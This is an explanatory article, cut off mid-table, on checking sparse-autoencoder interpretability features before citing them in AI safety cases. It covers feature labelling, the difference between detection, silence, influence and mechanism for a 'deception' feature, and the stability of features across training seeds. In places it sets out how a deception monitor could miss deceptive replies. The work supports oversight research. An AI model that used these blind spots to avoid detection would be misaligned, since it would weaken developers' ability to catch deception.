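# Checking interpretability features before relying on them in safety arguments

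## What is a feature, and what can be claimed with one?

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from the numbers inside it. One of its most widely used tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rewrite a language model's internal state as a sum of a few pieces from a very large set. Each piece is called a feature, and the full set is called a dictionary. Researchers give a feature a short label, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge", "errors in code" or "deception", based on the text that activates it.

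People who work on AI safety are interested in features because of labels like "deception". A developer might watch a feature with such a label while the model runs, or cite it in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. It divides that conclusion into smaller claims, each of which needs its own evidence. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) mentions a 2024 proposal by Grosse to use features in this way against sabotage and deception, and adds that it is hard to validate whether the features capture every worrying pattern of reasoning.

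### Why not read the neurons?

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model's state at a given token is a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called the activation vector. These numbers usually can't be interpreted one at a time, because the neuron (the unit that produces one of the numbers) usually doesn't stand for a single thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

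The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, spread over many neurons. A space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Researchers measure how close two directions are to perpendicular with cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

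In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition in networks small enough to draw. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present in most inputs, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four of them, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five as the corners of a pentagon. Features arranged this way interfere with each other. Neighbouring corners have a cosine similarity of about 0.31, so one feature at full strength looks like each of its neighbours at 0.31. A network can still work with this interference if neighbouring features are rarely active together and a later non-linear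 step filters out small values. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

A neuron can also come to respond to more than one feature without superposition. Bricken and colleagues show this with a small calculation. They consider a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally likely, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes two features, because its loss is lower.

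### How a sparse autoencoder works

If concepts are directions, and only a few are active at any moment, then a method that searches for sparsely active directions might recover them. An SAE is such a method. Its encoder takes an activation vector x and computes how active each feature is:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Row i of the matrix W_enc determines what feature i responds to, and the bias b_enc shifts the threshold that a response has to pass. The decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activation:

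$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here d_i is the decoder direction of feature i. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average over many activation vectors:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term is an L1 penalty, which grows with each feature's activation and pushes most features to zero on most inputs. λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty includes the length of d_i because training could otherwise reduce it by making activations tiny and directions very long. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied this form of the loss to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic.

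*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaced the L1 penalty with TopK, a rule that keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the reconstruction error alone. With TopK, researchers can set the number of active features directly instead of tuning λ to reach it. TopK also avoids L1's side effect of shrinking every activation towards zero, including those that should be large.

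Other variants change the same step. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compares five: ReLU with L1, TopK, BatchTopK (which limits the total number of active features across a batch of inputs), HierarchicalTopK (one SAE trained to work at several values of k) and JumpReLU (which has a separate learned threshold for each feature).

A toy example shows the effect the choice can have. In it, activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three features, "negotiation", "deception" and "cooking". Each feature uses the same direction for encoding and decoding. The ReLU version has a bias of −0.5 on every feature, the TopK versions have none, and the input is x = (2, 0.5).

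| Feature | Direction | Dot product with x | ReLU | TopK, k = 1 | TopK, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| negotiation | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| deception | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| cooking | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Reconstruction* | | | (1.5, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0.5) |
| *Squared error* | | | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

The ReLU version removes the weak response and also reduces the strong one by 0.5. With λ = 0.1, its penalty is 0.15 and its total loss is 0.65. The input has a component of 0.5 along the deception direction in all three columns, but the deception feature fires in only one. The language model is the same in all three, so whether the feature fires depends on a setting of the SAE.

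Real dictionaries are much larger and less tidy. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% outside the dictionary. Roughly 2% of the features in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning that they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead features when they took no countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in an SAE with 16 million features by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct the remaining error. But when they replaced GPT-4's activations with this SAE's reconstructions, its predictions fell to the level of a model trained with 10%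 of GPT-4's compute.

### Where the label comes from

Features get their labels after this training, which makes no reference to deception or bridges. Researchers run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages on which a feature is most active. A person or a language model then looks for what the passages have in common and writes a description.

Templeton and colleagues also had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the description fitted the activating text, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Such a rating covers only text on which the feature fires, so it misses text that contains the concept but doesn't activate the feature. Some automated scoring methods have the opposite flaw and give high scores to labels that are too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation that covers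 every "stop" still scores well.

Sharkey and colleagues collect more fundamental objections to labeling features from examples. In one experiment, human annotators gave the same direction in BERT, an older language model, very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. Labeling from examples also tends to produce plausible descriptions for arbitrarily chosen directions. A label is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about the feature.

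Researchers test the hypothesis with a few standard tools. A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to read a concept from a model's activations. It can show that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Ablation sets a feature's activation to zero while the model runs, whereas steering forces the feature on or adds its direction to the activations. In both cases, researchers observe how the output changes. They commonly measure detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. For example, if a feature is more active on the deceptive reply in 90% of all possible pairs of one deceptive and one honest reply, its AUROC is 0.9. Random guessing would score 0.5.

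### Four claims under one label

Take a feature labelled "deception", and let the concept that matters be the model deceiving its own user. Someone who points to this feature in an argument could mean any of the following:

1. **Detection.** When the feature fires, the model is deceiving its user.
2. **Silence.** When the feature does not fire, the model is not deceiving its user.
3. **Influence.** Changing the feature's activation changes how deceptively the model behaves.
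4. **Mechanism.** The feature is a working part of the process that ordinarily produces the model's deceptive replies.

A monitoring claim, that watching the feature will reveal deception, requires detection to limit false alarms. It also requires silence if people are to be reassured when the monitor doesn't fire. A circuit claim, that certain features connected in a certain way produce the behaviour, requires mechanism. For the features they examined closely, Templeton and colleagues tried to establish influence and a weaker form of detection that they call specificity, which means that when the feature is active, the concept is present in the text. The difference between specificity and detection hardly matters for bridges, but it matters a great deal for deception because a model can be honest while reading a text full of deception.

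A feature can fail at detection alone. Suppose it fires in every conversation in which the model deceives its user, but also when the model summarises a novel about a con man or warns somebody about phishing. An inactive feature is still evidence that the model isn't deceiving its user, steering still makes the model more deceptive, and the deceptive replies still depend on the feature. But an active feature doesn't reliably indicate deception. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. Sharkey and colleagues concede that it may be hard to separate features that recognise deception from mechanisms that cause it, but they argue that a method which flags both can still help to catch the latter. This seems right as long as somebody has time to sort out the false positives.

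If a deception feature fires only on outright false statements, it will miss replies that mislead by leaving something out. The claim that the feature's silence means no deception then fails, even though the feature fires only when the model lies, ablating it makes the model lie less, and the lies are mediated by it. The claim about silence can also fail because the feature's response is below the encoder's threshold, as in the toy example, because the concept lies in the part of the activation that the dictionary does not reconstruct, or because the dictionary has no suitable feature. Sharkey and colleagues report a finding that SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat data did. Changing only the random seed can also give a substantially different dictionary. Even a feature with the correct direction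 may fail to fire. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports an audit of two small SAEs with 128 features each, in which some features matched their target direction to three decimal places but never fired on 500 samples that contained the target.

Influence is harder to distinguish from mechanism, since removing a working part ought to make a difference. But if a second pathway takes over when the deception feature is set to zero, the ablated model deceives as much as before, even though the feature was producing the deception until then. Sharkey and colleagues list such backup behaviour among the known problems of circuit research. Forcing the feature on may also have no effect, if later layers respond to it only in combination with another feature that is absent from an honest conversation. An intervention that has no effect is therefore weaker evidence against a mechanism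 than it seems.

Conversely, a feature can pass every test except the one for mechanism. For example, a model might compute its deceptive replies elsewhere, while the feature only reflects the result. The feature activates on all of those replies and on nothing else. Adding its direction at a strength that never occurs in ordinary text also makes the model lie, because doing so triggers other computations downstream. A developer could use this feature to detect deception, and even to steer the model, but would be wrong to say it causes anything the model does without intervention.

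In real models, a feature's activity can be a poor guide to its causal effect. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and ablated each active feature in turn. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal most affected the answer, "Sacramento". The feature for California, an obvious intermediate step, was among the top five by ablation effect but ranked 97th by activity. They call the example somewhat cherry-picked, so the exact numbers are only weak evidence, but anyone who had gone by activity alone would have missed the California feature.

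## Does a feature come back when the dictionary is retrained?

Retraining an SAE with a new random seed can give a substantially different dictionary, because the seed sets the SAE's starting weights and the loss has many local minima. Suppose a developer finds a feature labelled "deception" in one dictionary, then retrains with a new seed and finds nothing like it. The feature's appearance in the first dictionary depended partly on an arbitrary choice of seed, which makes it harder to argue that the language model itself uses the feature as a unit.

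A feature that doesn't come back when the dictionary is retrained may still be a good detector, since a monitor would keep using the dictionary that contains it. But its instability casts doubt on the claim that it reflects the model's mechanism. Instability also makes a dictionary with no deception feature less reassuring, because training with another seed might have produced one.

### Matching features between runs

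The check begins with N + 1 SAEs that differ only in seed. One is the anchor, whose features researchers are examining, and the other N are comparisons. Feature order is arbitrary, so feature 500 in one run does not correspond to feature 500 in another, and researchers compare directions instead. They scale every decoder direction to length 1 and compute the cosine similarity between each anchor feature and each comparison feature.

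Two rules are commonly used to pair features across dictionaries. The highest-cosine rule pairs each anchor feature with the most similar feature in the comparison dictionary, even if several anchor features end up with the same partner. One-to-one assignment uses each comparison feature at most once and chooses the pairing with the largest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm can find efficiently. Under either rule, a pair counts as a match if its cosine similarity reaches a threshold, usually 0.7. That threshold corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, which is much smaller than chance would typically produce in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular.

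The rules can disagree. Take two tiny dictionaries, with features A1 and A2 in the anchor and B1 and B2 in the comparison, and these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The highest-cosine rule pairs both anchor features with B1, and both match. One-to-one assignment pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, because their total similarity of 1.3 is higher than the 1.1 from the alternative pairing. A2 then has a similarity of only 0.4 and no longer matches. The choice of rule seems to matter little in real dictionaries. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched from highest cosine to one-to-one assignment, the two sets of matched features overlapped by about 98%.

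Paulo and Belrose (2025) use a stricter test in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They run the one-to-one assignment twice, once on decoder directions and once on encoder directions, and count a feature as shared only if it has the same partner in both assignments and both similarities are at least 0.7. Checking the encoder makes sense because two features could add the same direction to the reconstruction but respond to different text.

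With several comparison runs, each anchor feature i gets an estimated reappearance probability, the share of runs in which it finds a match:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{X_i}{N}$$

X_i is the number of comparison runs that contain a match. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if this estimate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05.

Another measure describes whole dictionaries instead of single features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), which is the average similarity of all pairs under the best one-to-one assignment. For two dictionaries with m features each, and directions a and a′, it is

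$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\cos\!\left(a_i,\,a'_{\sigma(i)}\right)\right|$$

where σ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. There is no threshold, so bad pairs count too, with whatever similarity they have. The absolute value means that two opposite directions count as a perfect match, which is generous for features whose activations can't be negative.

In the tiny example, the two dictionaries have a PW-MCC of 0.65. The share of their features that match is 50% under one-to-one assignment and 100% under highest-cosine matching.

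### How many runs does it take?

Published comparisons often use two or three runs. That is enough to estimate what fraction of a dictionary's features reappear, since the estimate averages over thousands of features, but far too few to judge any single feature. Among features with a 0.7 probability of reappearing in each run, about 49% would match in both of two comparison runs and so look perfectly stable.

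A feature that has probability p of matching in each run matches in all N runs with probability p^N. If a feature does match in all N runs, the 95% lower bound on p is 0.05^(1/N), the value at which this would happen only 5% of the time.

| Comparison runs (N) | 95% lower bound on p if all match | Chance that all match if p = 0.7 | Chance that all match if p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 49% | 98% |
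| 4 | 0.47 | 24% | 96% |
| 10 | 0.74 | 3% | 90% |
| 59 | 0.95 | practically 0 | 55% |

Showing that a feature comes back at least 95% of the time takes 59 matches in 59 comparison runs, which requires 60 dictionaries. Even a feature that comes back 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of passing that test. Allowing one miss raises the requirement to 93 comparison runs. Gerasimov and colleagues had 95 and counted a feature as "stable" if it missed at most four, which gives a lower bound of about 90% on how often it comes back.

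These bounds hold for a feature that somebody picked before looking at the matches. If a dictionary contains 1,000 features that each have a 0.3 probability of reappearing in a run, about eight of them will match in all four comparison runs by luck. A developer who searches the dictionary for a deception feature that reappeared every time may well pick one of those eight. The developer can avoid this by choosing the feature first or by testing it again on fresh seeds.

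Training sixty dictionaries is practical for a small model but probably not for a frontier model, so researchers also look for signs of stability within a single training run, such as how many other directions lie close to a feature's direction.

### How much of a dictionary comes back?

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. By their strict definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model from Meta, 30% were shared. The similarities between paired features clustered at high and low values, so most features either had a clear counterpart in the other SAE or had nothing close to one.

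They then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia model. Around 35% of an SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share shrank slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it significantly better than one that falls to zero. If that trend holds, retraining a few more times won't find every feature.

Many of the features without a counterpart had good labels. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 when a language model used it to predict where the feature fires, but the assignment matched the feature to one with a similarity of only 0.10. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that a feature will reappear.

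In the largest experiment on individual features, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the seventh layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time. The mean reappearance probability was about 0.75. Again, most features had probabilities near 0 or 1. In a comparison of SAE types at this setting, 52% of the TopK features were stable and about 10% were unstable. The unstable share varied widely across models and layers. It was 22% in the fourth layer of GPT-2 but only 0.5% in the eighteenth layer of Google's Gemma-2 2B.

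Song and colleagues are the most optimistic. Their TopK SAEs reached a PW-MCC of 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma-2 2B. They argue that the right design can make features consistent across training runs, and that researchers should report consistency routinely.

The 0.80 figure is an average similarity, not a share of features, so comparing it with 30% and 0.75 doesn't show that Song and colleagues and Gerasimov and colleagues roughly agree, or that Paulo and Belrose are the outliers. A PW-MCC of 0.69 could mean that every feature has a partner at 0.69, in which case none passes the usual threshold, or that 64% of features have a perfect copy while the rest have partners at 0.15. Song and colleagues do give a breakdown for the TopK SAE on Pythia, where 83% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58.

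The mean reappearance probability is closer to what Paulo and Belrose measured, because it equals the share of features one would expect to find again in one more run. But the gap between 0.75 and 42% still reflects several differences between the studies. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder to match, used a dictionary twice as large, and studied a different model at a different place within it. They found that larger dictionaries overlap less, but Gerasimov and colleagues found no such general rule. Quadrupling the dictionary reduced the unstable share from 22% to 9% in the fourth layer of GPT-2 but raised it from 6% to 47% in the seventh layer of Pythia-160M.

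Both teams fed every SAE the same data in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. This isolates the effect of the seed, but it probably makes features easier to match than they would be after retraining from scratch on freshly shuffled data. Neither team measured how much easier. The seed-count arithmetic has the same limit because it applies to retraining with exactly the same recipe.

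Features with similar directions also tend to have similar labels. Song and colleagues had a language model describe both features in a pair and rate how similar the descriptions were on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs whose directions had a similarity above 0.58 scored 8.3 on average, compared with 1.7 for pairs below about 0.11.

### Does TopK make features more stable or less?

Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Song and colleagues found the reverse, with L1 SAEs scoring 0.47 against 0.82 for TopK on Pythia-160M, and 0.57 against 0.79 on Gemma-2 2B.

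Dead features probably explain much of this. A feature that never fires gets little or no training, so its direction stays close to its random start and can't match anything in another run. PW-MCC still includes it in the average. If half of a dictionary were dead and matched its partners with a similarity of 0.15, while the other half matched at 0.85, PW-MCC would be 0.50. Song and colleagues observe that their L1 SAEs had more dead or nearly dead features, which lowered the average. Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained with an extra loss term that revives dead features, agreed with Paulo and Belrose. With about 62 features active at a time, 0.3% of their L1 features were unstable and 81% were stable.

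The choice of sparsity also favoured TopK. Song and colleagues tried several settings for each design and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC. On Pythia, the TopK setting they kept was k = 20, the smallest they tried, and both other teams found that TopK features become less stable as k grows. The chosen L1 penalty was the largest they tried, so an even larger one might have scored higher. Sparsity can't be the full explanation, though, because Gerasimov and colleagues still found 5% of features unstable at k = 32, far more than in the L1 version with twice as many active features.

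Song and colleagues have another argument for TopK. They prove that if a TopK SAE reconstructs its training data perfectly, and every possible combination of k features occurs in that data, then no two such combinations produce the same activation vector. Combined with a known theorem about sparse decompositions, this implies that the dictionary is unique up to reordering and rescaling. Neither condition holds for a real language model. Their experiment with artificial data came close to the ideal case, with 16 known directions in an 8-dimensional space and 3 active at a time. The TopK SAE recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, against 0.63 for the L1 version. Both figures compare a learned dictionary with the true directions, so they are not PW-MCC scores and don't directly measure agreement between seeds.

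The advantage also disappears when the artificial data get bigger. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated activations with 768 dimensions and about 60 active directions. With 3,072 true directions, TopK and ReLU SAEs both scored 0.98. With 6,144, TopK fell to 0.81 and ReLU only to 0.97. With 12,288, both failed, with TopK at 0.18 and ReLU at 0.37.

On balance, the L1 design looks more stable for features that fire, which are the only ones a developer would cite. But it reconstructs the activations less accurately. In the comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, the L1 dictionary explained 83% of their variance, compared with 89% for the TopK dictionary.

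### Agreement compared with chance

A similarity score should be compared with a null, the score that the same measure would give if there were nothing to find. For matching, the natural null is a pair of random dictionaries. The highest of m random cosine similarities in a space of d dimensions is roughly √(2 ln m / d), which is about 0.16 for dictionaries the size of the GPT-2 ones (m = 16,384 and d = 768). At this size, hardly any feature will pass a threshold of 0.7 by chance, but an average such as PW-MCC would be about 0.16 even for random dictionaries. This chance score is higher in spaces with fewer dimensions. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports a mean similarity of about 0.35 for SAEs trained on networks that solve physics equations, which could be well above chance or close to it, depending on the number of dimensions.

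Comparing decoders against this null can show that a dictionary needs more training even when its reconstruction looks good. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that when training had a limited compute budget and reused a fixed store of activations, reconstruction could appear to have converged while decoder similarity between seeds was still within 1.5% of the random null. The SAEs reconstructed the activations well, but their directions agreed barely more than random ones would. Longer training made the decoders more similar, but agreement on when features fire and what they do lagged behind. The paper recommends reporting reconstruction together with decoder matching relative to a null, agreement of activations on unseen data, and a check against known truth or a practical task.

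Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, measures how far agreement between dictionaries lags behind reconstruction in a small model trained on arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The average highest cosine between TopK dictionaries kept climbing for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, which is 2.44 times its null. This implies a null of about 0.30, so a raw score of 0.3 in this model would have meant no agreement beyond the null.

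The amount of data has a similar effect in larger models. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using the strict definition of a shared feature. Reconstruction was close to the reference even for the small budgets. The features were not:

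| Training tokens | Shared with the reference, BatchTopK | Shared with the reference, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

For SAEs trained on Gemma-2 2B, the encoder and decoder assignments already matched two thirds of the BatchTopK features to the same partner at 5 million tokens, although the directions were mostly still far apart. An SAE therefore seems to settle roughly where each feature goes long before it settles the feature's direction.

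Ghosh and colleagues compared data budgets rather than seeds, and their runs may even have shared their starting weights. In two of the three matched pairs they print as examples, the feature has the same index number in both dictionaries. With thousands of features, this would be extremely unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights. If they did start from the same weights, agreement between fresh seeds at these budgets could be even lower. The SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, all started from the same seed, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that this helped other researchers match features between its layers.

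In the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, the share of unstable features fell early in training, then levelled off at about 8%, even at 10 billion tokens. A short training run is therefore only one cause of instability.

Random dictionaries provide a chance baseline for the matching step. To test the whole procedure, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing for the SAEs to find. Stability collapsed across a wide range of thresholds, but the automatic labels could still get high scores. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result for SAEs that kept some weights at or near their random starting values. These scored almost as well as fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on probing with a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). An SAE with a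 frozen decoder would necessarily fail a comparison across seeds, because its directions never move from their random starting values. Retraining can therefore catch a failure that these other scores miss.

Agreement between seeds does not prove that a feature is real, because all the runs could share a flaw in the training recipe. The best evidence that agreement is usually informative comes from artificial data. Across 16 settings and several training methods, Choi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how well dictionaries from different seeds agreed and how well they recovered the true directions. Nobody can check directly whether the correlation is as strong for real activations, because their true directions are unknown.

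### What the unstable features look like

In the GPT-2 dictionaries, unstable features fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Unstable features also tend to respond to how words look, with typical descriptions such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words" or "words ending in the substring '-el'". Stable features more often respond to how words work in a sentence, such as reflexive pronouns or phrases like "so as to". The word "substring" appears in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% and 32%. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy on a balanced test set of 100.

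Other studies also found that rare features are less reliable. In the TopK SAEs of Song and colleagues, features that fired on fewer than about 2.4 tokens per million had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent group. Paulo and Belrose found that the rarest features usually had no counterpart, although quite a few unmatched features fired more often than the average shared feature.

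Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable features matter by masking them, which means setting their activations to zero in the reconstruction. They measured how much variance the reconstruction still explained and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when it continued from that reconstruction. Since unstable features fire less often, they masked four of them for every stable one. Judging by average firing frequencies, the masked unstable features were together active about 1.6 times as often as the masked stable ones. Even so, masking many unstable features changed the reconstruction only slightly and the predictions modestly, while masking far fewer stable features did much more damage.

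Gerasimov and colleagues think that unstable features are not noise, and their geometric results support this view.

### Same plane, different features

A hypothetical language model stores the time of day as a direction in a plane, like the hand of a 24-hour clock, with midnight at 0 degrees and noon at 180. The text it processes mentions all times equally often. An SAE has three features available to represent this plane.

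With one seed, it learns the directions for midnight, 8:00 and 16:00, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. With another seed, it learns 4:00, noon and 20:00, at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set of directions can produce every point in the plane by adding at most two of its members with non-negative weights. The second dictionary represents noon with one feature. The first represents it by activating 8:00 and 16:00 together at full strength:

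$$\left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)+\left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)=(-1,\,0)$$

At 8:00, the first dictionary needs one feature and the second needs two. Because all times are equally common, neither dictionary is better on average, and the seed determines which one the SAE learns. The highest similarity between a feature in one and a feature in the other is cos 60° = 0.5, so none match. Every feature has a reasonable label, but a researcher looking for a noon feature will find one only in the second dictionary, even though the model represents noon the same way in both cases.

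This is basis ambiguity, in which the SAE describes the same region of activation space with directions that vary between runs. It arises because the activations fill the plane. If the model represented only three times of day, each with its own direction, there would be a best set of directions, and the SAE could find it in every run.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but the features in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. The plane itself came back much more reliably than expected by chance.

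Real dictionaries show signs of the same thing. The unstable features of one GPT-2 dictionary span a region that also accounts well for the unstable features of the others. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their direction in one dictionary worked almost as well on another. So the unstable features occupy a reproducible region of activation space.

The location is not very precise, however. Gerasimov and colleagues estimate that unstable features effectively use between 59% and 65% of the 768 available dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable ones. A developer who can say only that the deception signal lies somewhere in a region of 450 to 500 dimensions has said little about where it is. It would be more useful to find a small subspace specific to deception and show that it returns after retraining. The experiments so far don't do that. Gerasimov and colleagues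 also caution that basis ambiguity may not explain every unstable feature.

### What a stability filter could throw away

Gerasimov and colleagues recommend cross-seed stability as a "practical faithfulness filter" and use it to build a dictionary. They pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probabilities and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. Its score for automatic interpretation rose from 0.82 to 0.85, but its results on two tests of targeted intervention were slightly worse.

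Such a filter might remove features that matter for safety along with those for word endings and name fragments. Rare features are less stable, and some of the concepts that matter most for safety, such as a model planning to mislead its own developers, are likely to be very rare in the ordinary text on which SAEs train. This is an inference, since none of these studies tested whether safety-relevant features are unusually unstable. The descriptions of unstable features in GPT-2 also suggest that most of them could be discarded without losing anything useful.

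The masking experiment can miss features that matter for safety, because it measures average effects on ordinary text. Suppose a feature fires on one token in a million, and masking it raises the loss on that token by 5 nats. The average loss rises by only 0.000005 nats, so the feature would look unimportant even if that token was the start of an attempt at sabotage.

Song and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data suggest why features for rare concepts may change between training runs. Their SAE had far fewer features than there were true directions, and it used a disproportionately large share of them for the most common groups. Rare groups got too few features to represent each direction separately, and different runs represented those directions in different ways. If real SAEs behave like this, a rare concept may be unstable because the dictionary is too small, rather than because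 the language model lacks the concept. In that case, a larger dictionary or training text in which the concept is more common might help.

A low reappearance probability is a good reason not to cite a single feature as part of the model's machinery, though the concept may still be worth studying. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained their pooled dictionary further, some features drifted towards directions that reappear less often, apparently because those directions helped with reconstruction. The same caution applies to experiments that change a feature to change behaviour. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) found that, in one test on an astronomy model, changing only the seed could shift the result by up to 18.4 percentage points.

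## Can one training run predict which features would come back?

Retraining takes so much compute that many people who use a dictionary will never do it. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reports that training one SAE with 32,768 features on a single layer of Gemma-2 2B, using 1.5 billion tokens, took about 12 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU. At that rate, training the 60 dictionaries needed to show that a feature comes back at least 95% of the time would take 720 GPU-hours for one layer of a small model. People who download a published dictionary often have only the run that its developers released.

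In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested six possible signs, all taken from a single training run, that a feature is stable.

### Six measurements and a classifier

Lim and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on the third layer of Pythia-70m, a very small language model with 512-dimensional activation vectors. They trained three seeds for each of k = 64, 128 and 256, and saved every SAE at six points between 50 million and 1 billion training tokens. As in the earlier seed studies, all runs used the same data in the same order.

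They labelled a feature stable if it had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both of the other dictionaries, and unstable if it had a match in neither. They didn't label features that matched in only one, and excluded them from the fit. The shares they report imply that this excluded roughly 13% of all features at k = 64 and 1 billion tokens. Excluding these in-between cases makes the classifier's task easier than classifying an arbitrary feature would be.

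They also dropped features that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million test tokens, because averages over so few cases are unreliable. At k = 64, this removed less than 3% of the dictionary. But the cut-off is about one firing per 13,000 tokens, so a feature for something as rare as sabotage might get no prediction.

The measurement that turned out to matter most is neighbour crowding, the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary:

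$$c_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j \in N_{10}(i)} \cos(d_i, d_j)$$

The table lists all six, with the AUROC that each reaches alone and the AUROC that the other five reach without it.

| Statistic | What it measures | Alone | Other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour crowding | Average similarity to the ten nearest features | 0.816 | 0.837 |
| Reconstruction contribution | Rise in squared error on a token when the feature is set to zero, averaged over tokens where it fires | 0.802 | 0.867 |
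| Mean activation | Average strength when the feature fires (logarithm) | 0.780 | 0.831 |
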